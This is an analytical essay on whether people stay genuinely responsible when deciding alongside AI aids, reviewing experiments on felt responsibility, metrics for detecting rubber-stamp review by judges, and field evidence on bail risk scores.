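Some researchers have found that people feel more responsible beside a machine than beside another person. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) asked people to imagine processing bank loans with either another employee or an AI. The team then made a mistake, such as rejecting applicants in a discriminatory way, and nothing in the story indicated which member had caused it. In the first of four studies, 302 people rated their own responsibility at 47.8 out of 100 with an AI teammate and 40.8 with a human one. In two later studies the gap was about ten points.

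Nyilasy and colleagues attribute this to perceived autonomy. People assume that an AI works within instructions and limits set by others, so they hold the human responsible as the only team member with real discretion. Their participants only imagined a mistake, though, and people may accept blame more readily for an imaginary error than for one that could have consequences for them.

These results are compatible with those from the dictator game, because nobody in the loan studies worked alone. Together, the results suggest that people feel less responsible when they share a decision than when they make it alone, and that sharing it with a machine reduces this feeling no more than sharing it with a person does, and possibly less. A judge might therefore feel more responsible if software replaced a clerk who used to check the files before she saw them, but less responsible if nobody had checked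 them before.

Research on advice also suggests that people see machine advisers as less responsible than human ones. In *Choosing between human and algorithmic advisors*, an experiment with 806 people on medical and financial decisions, participants saw human advisers as more responsible than algorithms, and this affected which adviser they chose. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) also found that human advisers were rated slightly more responsible than AI advisers, but the difference was about a tenth of the usual spread in the ratings.

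### Giving the decision away

A judge who signs without reading has in effect handed the decision to the software, and she might do so because she doesn't want the responsibility. Hüholt (2026), in the Karlsruhe dissertation *Artificial Intelligence in Human Domains*, tested this motive in two experiments with 5,639 participants. They had to choose between donating $5 for a mosquito net to protect one child from malaria and $7 for vitamin A supplements for seven children. The researchers paid out the donation for one participant in ten. Before choosing, some participants could hand the decision to another participant, and others could hand it to an AI.

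People were more willing to delegate to the AI than to a person. In the first experiment, with 800 people, 17% delegated to the AI, compared with 6.75% who delegated to a person. In the second, with larger samples from Germany and the United States, 27.8% delegated to the AI and 18.3% to a person. In that experiment, people delegated to the AI more often when the donation was real than when it was hypothetical (29.7% versus 25.9%), but delegated to a person less often (15.9% versus 20.7%).

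Participants in the second experiment also rated their responsibility on a five-point scale, answering questions about how responsible they wanted to be, how responsible they felt and how much moral duty they felt. Among those offered a human delegate, people who delegated averaged 3.21 and people who kept the decision averaged 3.97. Among those offered an AI, the averages were 3.13 and 4.13. Hüholt concludes that people feel less responsible when they delegate, and more so when they delegate to an AI.

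However, participants chose for themselves whether to delegate, and people who feel little responsibility for a decision may be the ones who give it away. One can get around this by averaging over everyone offered the same delegate, since chance determined who got which offer:

AI offered: 0.278 × 3.13 + 0.722 × 4.13 = 3.85

Person offered: 0.183 × 3.21 + 0.817 × 3.97 = 3.83

The two averages are almost equal, so on this measure people offered an AI felt about as responsible overall as people offered a person. The gap between those who delegated and those who did not was wider among people offered an AI, but this may be only because more people with a weak sense of responsibility delegated, which raised the average among those who did not. Everyone in the experiment could delegate, so it cannot show whether having that option makes people feel less responsible.

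In the first experiment, people who delegated to the AI more often gave its ability as their reason than a wish to hand over responsibility. Of these 68 people, 30 wrote that the AI would make a better decision and 13 that they wanted to hand over responsibility. Of the 27 who delegated to a person, only one expected a better decision and 12 wanted to hand over responsibility.

Hüholt suspects that this good opinion of the AI is partly an excuse. In the second experiment, people who could delegate to the AI rated its capability for such decisions at 2.81 out of 5 when the donation was real and 2.63 when it was hypothetical. People who could delegate only to a person rated AI at 2.47 in both cases. People seem to have thought better of the AI when they had a real decision to give it. If so, wanting to escape responsibility can lead people to overrate AI, and the two are not independent causes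 of poor checking. A judge facing a painful eviction case might talk herself into trusting the software.

The effect is small, less than a fifth of the usual spread in ratings, and even the higher average is below the middle of the scale. The study also had no measure of the AI's true capability against which to compare the ratings.

### A partner who might act first

Psychologists also study the sense of agency, the simpler feeling of causing events through one's own actions. It differs from feeling responsible, since a driver who skids on ice may feel responsible for a crash without having felt in control. But a person who feels she hardly influenced an outcome has an easy reason to feel less responsible for it.

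Le, Burke and Bayliss (2026), in *Working with an Online Artificial Partner*, measured people's sense of control in a simple online game. Players had to press a key to stop a growing circle before it turned red. The longer they waited, the fewer points they lost, but they lost the most if the circle turned red. They played some rounds alone and others with "Bobby", a program shown as a smiling cartoon face, which sometimes stopped the circle for them. After each round, they rated how much control they had felt over the outcome, from 1 to 100.

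In the first experiment, the 123 players included in the analysis gave an average rating of 68.7 alone and 63.5 with Bobby. The researchers analysed only rounds in which the player had stopped the circle herself, so people felt less control even over outcomes they had caused. In the second experiment, with 102 players, the researchers added rounds in which Bobby watched but could not act. The averages were 71.6 alone, 69.7 with Bobby watching and 62.0 with Bobby able to act. Only the last was significantly lower. The possibility that Bobby might step in lowered the ratings, as one would expect if people feel less responsible because somebody else could do the job.

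A second measure, the perceived delay between an action and its effect, moved in the opposite direction. People tend to perceive this delay as shorter than it is when they cause the effect deliberately. Researchers often treat the shortening as an unconscious sign of agency, though some think it reflects only the perception of cause and effect. Players in the first experiment reproduced the delay at 98% of its true length when alone and 91% when playing with Bobby, so by this measure they had a stronger sense of agency with a partner. Le and colleagues suggest that the ratings reflect a conscious judgment about responsibility, while the perceived delay reflects how strongly the mind links the action to its effect.

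It is unclear whether ordinary office software would have the same effect as Bobby. Le and colleagues describe experiments by Ciardo and colleagues in which people felt less control when a robot could stop a balloon from bursting, but not when a mechanical pump could. They take this to mean that the partner has to seem capable of intentions. But *The sense of agency when working with human and robotic partners*, a thesis, found that participants felt less control with any partner, whether they believed it was a person, a robot or a preprogrammed computer. If the partner does have to seem capable of intentions, an assistant that converses in full sentences seems more likely to reduce felt control than a line reading "legal requirements met".

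### When approval is the only option

How much choice a machine leaves people may matter more than whether it is present. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked 274 people to supervise a delivery drone that ran into ten critical situations, such as bad weather or a broken camera. Each time, the screen showed six possible actions, and participants had seven seconds to pick one or reject them all. For some participants, an AI greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. In the last situation, every action led to a crash, so that all participants had a failure to feel responsible for.

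People whom the AI left with one action felt less morally responsible than everyone else. Those with two, four or all six actions did not differ significantly from one another. People with one action could still reject it, but that would not have saved the drone, and they did so in only about 3% of cases.

These people also decided fastest, and they made the best decisions in the first nine situations, where the AI always left a correct action available. Their speed fits the theory's prediction that people decide faster when they feel less responsible. But it doesn't show that the feeling caused the speed, because pressing the only available button takes less time than choosing among six, however responsible someone feels.

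Everyone in the experiment used the same kind of system, so the experiment does not show how responsible they would have felt without one. It also does not show that the one-action group was mistaken, since people who cannot change an outcome arguably *are* less responsible for it. A judge can normally refuse an order, adjourn the case or ask for more documents. But if she has four minutes per file and only has time to sign, she may feel much like the one-action group.

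### How observers divide the blame

Outside observers also hold the human less responsible as the machine does more of the work. Liu and Li (2026), in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, gave 300 adults without legal expertise a short story about a legal recommendation that turned out badly because it gave too little weight to mitigating information. In the first of three versions, AI only searched and organised documents, and a human reviewer assessed the evidence. In the second, AI produced a recommendation with reasons, which the reviewer could check, change or reject. In the third, AI did most of the analysis, and the reviewer mainly looked for obvious procedural errors before confirming the result.

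On a scale from 1 to 7, readers rated the reviewer's responsibility at 5.56 in the first version, 4.44 in the second and 3.87 in the third. Their ratings of the AI's responsibility rose from 1.99 to 3.22 to 4.76. The reviewer's rating fell more between the first two versions than between the last two, even though in the second he could still inspect all the evidence and reject the recommendation.

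The third reviewer comes close to nominal review, and readers held him least responsible. This could create a bad incentive, because a judge who barely looks at a file might expect less blame for a mistake than one who studies it and gets it wrong. But the experiment cannot establish that readers excused the lack of checking, because the versions differed at once in what the AI could do, how much authority the reviewer had and how easily he could intervene. Readers may have blamed him less because he had less power, which would be reasonable. The readers were also observers aged 18 to 35, and their ratings do not directly measure how a reviewer would feel or how a disciplinary body would treat him.

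Nyilasy and colleagues found that observers, too, judge people more harshly when their teammate is an AI. In one study, readers rated a bank employee's responsibility for a serious error at 65.6 out of 100 when she had worked with an AI and 51.4 when she had worked with another person. This fits Liu and Li's result if observers, like decision-makers, think a machine can take some responsibility from a person but less than a colleague can.

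People judge themselves more leniently than others, though it is uncertain whether AI makes this worse. In a study by Nyilasy and colleagues, having an AI teammate did not widen this gap. People rated their own responsibility about nine points lower than another person's when the teammate was an AI, and about ten points lower when it was human. But Hüholt cites an experiment by Dong and Bocian (2024) in which people attributed more responsibility to an AI for their own wrongdoing than for someone else's.

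People blame an AI more when it seems to have a humanlike mind. In *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024), 180 people read about wrongs committed by AI systems, such as a photo program that labelled Black people as gorillas. They divided 100% of the responsibility among the AI, its programmers, the company and the government. On average, they assigned 7.8% to the AI, compared with 40.5% to the programmers and 34.8% to the company. People who thought the AI could plan, intend or feel assigned it more. Each extra point on a seven-point scale of perceived mind was associated with 3.8 percentage points more responsibility for the AI and about 3 fewer for the company.

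That result could mean only that people inclined to blame machines also imagine minds in them, so Joo ran experiments that varied how human the AI seemed. Some participants read about an unnamed program that ranked hospital staff for vaccination. Others read about a program called "Tay", described as a tall man of thirty who liked hiking and coffee and owned a dog. Joo concludes that perceiving a mind in an AI increases the blame it receives.

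The AI received a small share of the blame in Joo's first study, but Liu and Li's readers gave it 4.76 out of 7. This may be mainly because Liu and Li asked only about the reviewer and the AI, while Joo's participants could also blame the people who had built the system. Neither study establishes that a human-like assistant would reduce the blame on the judge who used it, because Joo's participants were not given a user to blame.

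### Which links have evidence

None of these experiments changed only how responsible people felt and then measured how closely they checked. Mosier found only a correlation between pilots' sense of accountability and their checking. Researchers have also made people answer for their decisions, but that changes what people stand to lose as well as how responsible they feel.

None of these studies measured how responsible sitting judges feel. The participants were students, people recruited online and other lay people. The Canadian survey of judges and lawyers comes closest, but it concerned protection from blame. Judges might react differently from students because they decide such cases every day and sign each order in their own name.

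| Link | State of the evidence | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| People feel less responsible with a machine than alone | Mixed | A drop of about 16 points in Kirchkamp and Strobel's game, but no significant difference on Cymek and colleagues' single question |
| People feel less responsible with a machine than with a human partner | Mostly contradicted | No difference in the dictator game, and the reverse in the studies by Nyilasy and colleagues |
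| People catch fewer errors beside a machine | Shown | Skitka's flight simulation and, less securely, the circuit boards |
| People spend less time or search less beside a machine | Not shown | No significant difference on the circuit boards |
| Overestimating a machine reduces scrutiny | Mixed | Results from Skitka's flight simulation point both ways |
| Feeling less responsible reduces scrutiny | Untested | No experiment here varied felt responsibility alone |
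| Wanting to hand over a decision improves people's opinion of AI | Small effect | Donation experiments reported by Hüholt |
| Observers hold the human less responsible as AI does more | Shown, cause unclear | One legal story in three versions by Liu and Li |
| A human-like AI draws more blame | Shown | Experiments by Joo |
| A human-like AI takes blame away from its user | Untested | Joo did not ask about a user |
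| Sitting judges feel less responsible when they use AI | Untested | No judges took part |

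## How to measure whether a human is still deciding

Auditors cannot learn whether a judge reviews her eviction files just by asking her, because people who miss errors are often confident that they have not. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people wrote short programs with an AI coding agent that sometimes produced code with a hidden defect. In 79% of the cases where participants missed the defect, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. So auditors have to look at what the judge does. They can start with figures the court already has, then collect others.

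In a hypothetical court, an aid recommends granting or refusing each of 1,000 applications and is right on 950. Reviewers working alone would get 880 right, including 40 of the 50 that the aid gets wrong. With the aid, they accept 98% of its correct recommendations and reject 40% of its wrong ones.

| Aid's recommendation | Files | Reviewers right alone | Reviewers right with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
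| Correct | 950 | 840 | 931 |
| Wrong | 50 | 40 | 20 |
| Total | 1,000 | 880 | 951 |

The 40% is realistic. In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode wrong AI advice 40.0% of the time when it came without an explanation and 37.7% when it came with one.

### Agreement

The agreement rate is the share of decisions that match the aid's recommendation. It is easy to measure because auditors need only the recommendations and the judges' orders. *Data Subject Rights*, a guide from the financial free zone Abu Dhabi Global Market (ADGM), tells organisations to monitor how often reviewers accept or reject an AI's output.

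The hypothetical reviewers accept 931 correct recommendations and 30 wrong ones, so they agree with the aid on 96.1% of files. They would have agreed with it on 850 files without seeing its recommendations (840 that both get right and 10 that both get wrong). Most of the agreement, which could look like deference, therefore comes from the reviewers and the aid reaching the same answer independently. Only about 11 percentage points come from the aid's influence. Auditors who know only the 96.1% cannot tell how much of the agreement comes from each source.

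Complete agreement with the machine is more suspicious. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software development, argues that someone who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing its output. This test needs many files, because a judge whose aid rarely fails may spend a morning reading every page and find nothing to override. Even if she overrides nothing in a year, she might be reading the files and missing the errors, as some of Manzey's students did.

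A reasonable number of overrides doesn't prove that the review works either. The aid makes 50 mistakes and the hypothetical reviewers override it 39 times, but 19 of those overrides reject correct advice. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) makes a similar point about high correction rates and recommends reviewing individual cases alongside the figures. Those cases should include some where the reviewer agreed with the aid. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests auditing a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping and requiring reviewers to give reasons whether they agree or disagree.

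An overall agreement rate can also hide that a reviewer has stopped checking some kinds of recommendation. *Meaningful human involvement*, a report by the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, describes a recruiting manager who reads the applications that software rates green but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. A judge might similarly read only the files that carry a warning. Suppose 200 of her 1,000 files carry one, and she follows the aid on 70% of those and signs the other 800 unread. Her overall agreement rate is 94%, lower than the hypothetical reviewers' rate, although she has stopped reviewing four-fifths of her files. Auditors should therefore calculate the rate separately for each kind of recommendation.

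### Changes of mind

To tell whether a judge deferred or agreed independently, auditors need to know what she would have decided alone. Researchers usually ask people for an answer, show them the advice and let them revise. Raees and Papangelis (2026) found that 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* used this two-step procedure. Researchers call the person who receives the advice the "judge", whatever her job.

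The usual measure is the switch fraction, which is how often people adopt the aid's answer when their first answer was different. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) considers only these disagreements when judging whether people rely on an AI appropriately, because when people already agree with the advice, it is unclear whether they are relying on it. Some researchers instead count changes of mind as a share of all decisions, which can give a very different number. The hypothetical reviewers would initially disagree with the aid on 150 files. If they never abandon an answer that the aid shares, they switch to its answer on 111 of those files, which is 74% of disagreements but 11% of all files.

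Decisions about amounts, such as the length of a sentence, need a different measure. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes the weight of advice, which is how far people move from their first answer towards the aid's. A judge who had 24 months in mind, sees a recommendation of 36 and settles on 30 has moved half the distance, so the weight is 0.5.

A high switch fraction can be appropriate. The aid is right in 110 of the 150 disagreements, so reviewers who could always tell which answer was right would switch 110 times. These reviewers switch 111 times, but some of those switches are on the wrong files. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates the loss from following an aid too often or too seldom from the loss from failing to tell when it is wrong. Perfect choices would give 990 correct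 decisions, since both the aid and the reviewers are wrong on the other 10 files. Reviewers who made 111 switches on the best files for them would get 989 right, and the actual reviewers get 951. Switching too often therefore loses one correct decision, and switching on the wrong files loses 38. Telling these reviewers to trust the aid less would achieve little unless they also got better at spotting its mistakes.

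Asking a judge to record her decision before she sees the AI's recommendation changes the behaviour that auditors want to measure, because she then has to open the file, which she might not otherwise do. Auditors can avoid this by giving a random sample of her files to other judges who do not see the recommendation. This shows how those judges would have decided, which is only a rough guide to how she would have decided without the AI.

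### Wrong advice accepted

Researchers define over-reliance in two ways. In what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, every acceptance of wrong advice counts, which gives 30 files in the hypothetical court. The stricter definition excludes the 10 files that the reviewers would have got wrong without the advice, which leaves 20. This is fairer to the reviewers, but it requires their answers from before they saw the advice.

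Accepting correct advice is also ambiguous, because someone who does so may have recognised that it was correct or may already have had the same answer (*Explain To Decide*, 2023). The reviewers accept 98% of the aid's correct recommendations, but they would have got most of those files right without it. On the 110 files where they were initially wrong and the aid was right, they switch 91 times (83%). On the 40 where they were initially right and the aid was wrong, they keep their own answer 20 times (50%). Researchers call these two rates relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance.

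Auditors need both, because anyone can avoid over-reliance by rejecting everything. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) evaluates oversight by how far it reduces harm, including the harm that human intervention causes. In the hypothetical court, the reviewers correct 20 of the aid's mistakes and add 19 of their own, so their review reduces the number of wrong files by only one.

However, the court now gets 71 more files right than reviewers working alone, even though its reviewers catch half as many of the aid's mistakes, 20 instead of 40. The gain is a good reason to keep the aid, but the drop in mistakes caught is a good reason not to assume that a judge's signature protects people when the aid fails. An overseer needs both figures, because one who looked only at accuracy might think that the review worked, and one who looked only at missed errors might withdraw an aid that helps most litigants.

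The litigants do not share the gain equally. The chance of a correct decision rises from 88% to 98% when the aid is right, but falls from 80% to 40% when it is wrong. If the aid's mistakes were scattered at random, everyone would face the same odds in advance, and most people might accept the use of the aid. But if it fails mainly on tenants who have legal guardians, that small group bears most of the harm, and better results for everyone else do not compensate them.

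In a real court, the hardest part is finding out which recommendations were wrong, because appeals reveal only some of the mistakes. A panel could decide a sample of cases again without seeing the aid's recommendations, since seeing them might lead to the same errors. Even then, the sample would contain few mistakes, so the estimate would be imprecise. If judges caught 20 of 50 mistakes, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to 54%.

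### Time and pages

Logs of the time a judge spends on a file and the pages she opens are better evidence that she did not review it than that she did. If sixty pages take twenty minutes to read, a judge who signs after forty seconds has not read them, but one who has the file open for twenty minutes may have been on the telephone. Judges who know the court is timing them may also leave files open for longer.

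The time a person spends on a task is some evidence of whether they are still deciding. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Some of the extra time was presumably spent fixing the defect, so the gap overstates how much longer they spent looking. When they caught the defect, they also spent more of their time not typing (62% against 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Software that treats keystrokes as a sign of attention could therefore mistake less attentive work for more attentive work. Eye movements did not reliably predict who would catch a defect, and heart and breathing measurements did not differ.

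The participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were useful only for comparing the same person's work across tasks. Among the 16 who caught one hidden defect and missed another, ratings averaged 0.93 points higher, on a five-point scale, for the task where they caught it. But people who generally rated themselves as more thorough than others did not check more. Likewise, it may make more sense to compare a judge's reading time with her own usual pace on similar files than with a colleague's.

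It also matters which pages she opens. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who used the underlying evidence more said they relied on the AI less, while those who used the AI's explanations more said they relied on it more. Both links were fairly weak. Still, a log should record opening a tenant's bank statement separately from opening the aid's summary of it, because she can find an error in the summary only by checking the statement.

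People can review faster without becoming less accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested a display that listed a task's requirements and an AI agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change. If a court introduced such a display, its logs would show less time per file and a survey would show greater confidence, but neither would show whether judges caught more mistakes.

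### Planted errors

Auditors can create test files in which they know the aid's advice is wrong, and count how many of the errors the judge catches. This measures what an overseer most wants to know, without waiting for rare failures. The coding experiment used this method, and participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects (39%).

The result depends heavily on which errors the auditors plant. Participants fixed 75% of the defects in one programming task and 8% in another, so an auditor could make the same reviewers look very good or very bad by choosing between those tasks. Copying mistakes that the aid has really made, including subtle ones, makes a better test, but auditors can't plant a kind of failure they haven't thought of. If they don't know that the aid misses legal guardians, for example, they won't test whether reviewers catch that mistake.

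How often people catch errors also depends on timing. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a task in which the agent's code had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one task with correct code came in between. The second figure is uncertain because it comes from only six people, but it suggests that a visible failure makes people alert only briefly. Participants also caught more defects in the second half of the experiment (51%) than in the first (28%), after seeing how their earlier programs had done. A judge who knows she is being tested will probably do better than usual, so auditors should plant errors at irregular intervals and without warning.

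A catch rate also needs a baseline. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends regularly measuring how many planted faults reviewers catch unaided. A 40% catch rate that might seem acceptable for difficult files is worrying if the same reviewers catch 80% without the aid. The test should also include files where the aid is right but something looks odd, because otherwise a judge could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. In a court, the planted files must be fictional, and the auditors must stop any order made in them from taking effect. A court could also keep planting errors indefinitely to keep its judges alert, but then it would be measuring how judges perform when they expect planted errors.

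### How predictable is the judge?

Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, engineers at Tel Aviv University, have proposed a single score for how much a person contributes to a decision made with a machine. Their score, from *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), measures how unpredictable the person's decisions remain to someone who knows what the machine recommended. They call the score responsibility, by which they mean causal contribution, not felt responsibility, blame or legal liability.

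They measure unpredictability by entropy, which is a number for how uncertain an outcome is. If a judge grants half of all applications, guessing her next decision is like guessing a coin toss, and the entropy is 1 bit. If she grants every application, there is nothing to guess, and the entropy is 0. If she grants 90%, it is 0.47. The general formula, where *p*(*x*) is the probability of each possible decision, is:

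H(X) = −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*)

Let X be the judge's decision and Y the aid's recommendation. H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about her decision that remains after one has seen the recommendation. The score is the share of the original uncertainty that is left:

Responsibility = H(X|Y) / H(X)

A score of 0 means the recommendation determines the judge's decision, and a score of 1 means knowing the recommendation doesn't help predict the decision. Suppose recommendations and decisions both split evenly between granting and refusing, so H(X) is 1. If the judge agrees with the aid 95% of the time, whichever way it recommends, the remaining uncertainty is −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05, and the score is about 0.29. If she agrees 70% of the time, the score is about 0.88.

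Unlike the agreement rate, the score corrects for agreement by chance. Suppose the aid recommends granting 95% of applications, and a judge grants a random 95% without looking at the files or the aid. They will agree on 90.5% of files (0.95² + 0.05²), which looks like deference. But her score is 1, which correctly shows that the aid did not influence her.

But this judge gets the highest possible score without reading anything. Similarly, a judge who overrides 30% of recommendations by drawing lots scores 0.88, the same as one who overrides 30% after studying the files. The formula doesn't measure whether a decision was right or what the judge based it on.

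A careful judge can get a low score even if she decides every case herself. Suppose that she and an aid work separately, that each gets 99% of an even mix of cases right, and that their errors are independent. They will agree on about 98% of cases, and her score will be 0.14, although she has never seen the aid's output. Her decisions are predictable from the aid's because both respond to the same facts, so the low score is no evidence that she is not deciding. The score does reflect what Douer and Meyer want to measure, which is how much the person adds beyond the machine. She adds little, since almost every case would have ended the same way without her.

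Comparing scores with and without the aid is more informative. If recommendations and errors in the hypothetical court split evenly between grants and refusals, the reviewers score 0.61 without seeing the recommendations and 0.24 after seeing them. The drop reflects the aid's influence, which neither score would show alone, but it doesn't show whether that influence was good.

A higher score can even go with worse decisions. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, asked 60 students to judge whether a factory item was defective, using the length of a rectangle and a red or green signal from an aid. For half the students, good and defective items overlapped so much in length that their own judgment was poor. When these students had an accurate aid, they would have scored 12% if they had made the best possible use of both sources.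 They scored 46% because they gave their own judgment too much weight, and they would have made better decisions by simply following the signal. A court that set its judges a target score could encourage the same mistake.

The students had a fairly accurate sense of their own contribution. Those with poor judgment rated their contribution at 4.3 out of 7 with a weak aid and 2.5 with an accurate one, in line with the fall in their measured scores. So people may feel less responsible when working with a good machine partly because they notice that they contribute less.

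The score is also reliable only if a judge behaves consistently. If she studies the first twenty files of the morning and signs the last twenty unread, her average describes neither half, so auditors would have to calculate the score separately for different times of day.

Nobody can use this measure to assess a single eviction either, because it describes a pattern over many decisions. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, offer two other measures for single cases. The first compares what a rational person would conclude from all the evidence with what she would conclude from the machine alone and from her own observations alone. In their example, an alert on its own implies a 72% chance that something is wrong, the person's observation implies 1%, and the two together imply 8%. By their formula, her own information contributed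 79% of the conclusion. The second measure is how reasonable her action was given that conclusion. By that standard, she was right to ignore the alert, even though the alert turned out to be correct.

An appeal court would find those questions more useful than an average. But to answer them, somebody would have to quantify how strongly the returned envelope on page 40 suggests that the tenant never received notice. The first measure also describes what a rational judge would have concluded from the envelope, even if the actual judge never looked at it.

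## What judges have done with risk scores

Researchers have measured how risk scores affect real decisions in American courts, mostly at bail hearings, where a judge decides on what terms an arrested person can go home until trial. The judge has to guess whether the person will miss court or commit a crime in the meantime, and a risk score estimates the chance of this from how often people with similar records did so.

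Risk scores are usually simple enough to calculate by hand. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, describe the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which adds up points for factors such as the person's age, earlier convictions and missed court dates. It gives scores from 1 to 6 for the risks of missing court and committing a new crime, and a flag for the risk of violent crime. A second formula turns these scores into a recommendation, which the judge may accept, change or ignore.

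These tools make many mistakes. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk scores in criminal courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) cite an analysis of six bail tools that scored between 0.64 and 0.73 on a measure called the area under the curve. This is the chance that a tool gives a higher score to an arrested person who will offend or miss court if released than to one who will not. Tossing a coin would get 0.5, and a perfect tool would get 1.

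A recommendation also includes a policy choice that the score does not. In 2011 Kentucky's legislature recommended release without money bail for everyone with fewer than 14 points on a 24-point scale. Albright (2025) points out in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that this covered 90% of cases, although judges had been releasing only 32% of people on those terms. To match that rate, the legislature would have had to set the limit at 4 points. A judge could therefore accept every risk estimate and still reject most of the recommendations.

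### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

Imai and colleagues ran the first randomised field trial of a risk score, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), in Dane County, Wisconsin. A clerk numbered the cases as they arrived. The judge received a printout with the PSA scores, the recommendation and the facts behind them in even-numbered cases, and decided without it in odd-numbered ones. Court staff calculated the PSA in every case, so the researchers knew its recommendation even when the judge did not.

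The recommendation was either cash bail, which the person must deposit before going home, or a signature bond, which requires only a signed promise to return. The published analyses cover 1,891 first hearings. The percentages below come from counts in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), a later analysis of the trial.

| | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
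|---|---|---|
| Hearings | 943 | 948 |
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Cash bail when the PSA recommended cash bail | 43% | 52% |
| Signature bond when the PSA recommended one | 85% | 89% |
| Cash bail in all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The judge's decision matched the PSA's recommendation 70% of the time when the judge had not seen it. Seeing it raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4 points either way. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi incorrectly report the 70% as how often judges who received the PSA followed it.

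Without seeing the PSA, the judge would have disagreed with its recommendation in about 30% of cases. Assuming the PSA never led the judge to abandon a decision that matched its recommendation, the judge switched in about one in five of those disagreements (5.6 ÷ 30.1 = 0.19). That is far less than in the hypothetical court described earlier, where reviewers switched in three out of four disagreements.

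The judge required cash bail in a quarter of cases with or without the PSA, and Imai and colleagues conclude that the PSA had little overall impact. However, with the PSA, the judge was stricter when it recommended cash bail and more lenient when it recommended a signature bond, and these shifts cancelled out in the overall rate. Each shift is about as large as chance might produce, but together they account for the rise in agreement between the judge and the PSA.

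The extra agreement did not make the judge's decisions noticeably more accurate. A judge can make two kinds of error: giving a signature bond to someone who then misses court, and requiring cash bail from someone who would have come back on a signature bond. Researchers can count the first kind directly, but they can't observe what a person who got cash bail would have done on a signature bond. They can still compare the second kind between the two groups, because chance decided which cases got the PSA, so both groups should contain about the same share of people who would come back on a signature bond. If a smaller share of one group got a signature bond and came back, a larger share of that group must have faced cash bail needlessly.

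| | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Got a signature bond and missed court | 218 of 943 (23.1%) | 221 of 948 (23.3%) |
| Got a signature bond and came back | 487 of 943 (51.6%) | 484 of 948 (51.1%) |

The first kind of error rose by about 0.2 points and the second by about 0.6, so the PSA raised the total error rate by an estimated 0.8 points, with a margin of error of about 7 points either way. The trial is good evidence that the PSA did not greatly change the judge's accuracy, but it could easily have missed a modest improvement or harm.

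Ben-Michael and colleagues found that following every PSA recommendation would have led to significantly more errors than the judge made in predicting missed court dates and violent crimes. In particular, the PSA recommended cash bail for more people who would not have offended, so the judge was often right to disregard it.

The trial may understate the effect of a score in a court that uses one every day. A judge who decides every second case without the PSA stays in practice, and may also apply what they have learned from the PSA to those cases. Both would shrink the difference between the groups. The researchers also did not measure how closely the judge read the police officer's sworn account, which was available in every case. The judge could have read it less closely when given the PSA without changing many decisions.

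### Kentucky and Virginia

Before the trial, most arguments about risk scores concerned what they ought to achieve. In 2018, Stevenson examined Kentucky's experience in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* and wrote that there was virtually no evidence of how the tools affected jail numbers, crime or racial disparities. In a brief for the American Constitution Society (2018), she and Jennifer Doleac compared reforms in Kentucky and Virginia that were meant to keep low-risk offenders out of jail. The tools recommended less incarceration for a large share of defendants, but incarceration rates changed little or not at all. Judges also varied greatly in how closely they followed the tools.

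The Virginia tool gave judges a prediction of future offending when they sentenced people for felonies. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, a working paper by Stevenson and Doleac, found that high scores led to longer sentences and low scores to shorter ones, but found no robust evidence that reoffending fell as a result. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over the years, the opposite of what you would expect if familiarity made them complacent.

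In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) add that judges departed from the recommendations in systematic ways, which suggests they had aims other than preventing crime. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that a defendant's age, marital status and employment all predicted sentences more lenient than the tool recommended, while Black defendants tended to get longer ones. A judge might have good reasons to be lenient with a young offender whom the tool rates as risky, since punishment is not only about prediction. The racial pattern is harder to defend. A judge who departs from a machine's advice may have thought about the case, but may also introduce a prejudice that the advice did not contain.

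### The judges who beat the algorithm

Bail decisions are easier to assess than sentences because the judge has a narrower legal aim. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city in the United States. Under the law, these judges were to release most people while keeping missed court dates and new arrests to a minimum. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes.

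The judges overrode 18% of the recommendations. They released 54% of the people the algorithm recommended detaining, and detained 12% of those it recommended releasing. The figures were similar in Dane County when judges had the PSA, at 48% and 11%.

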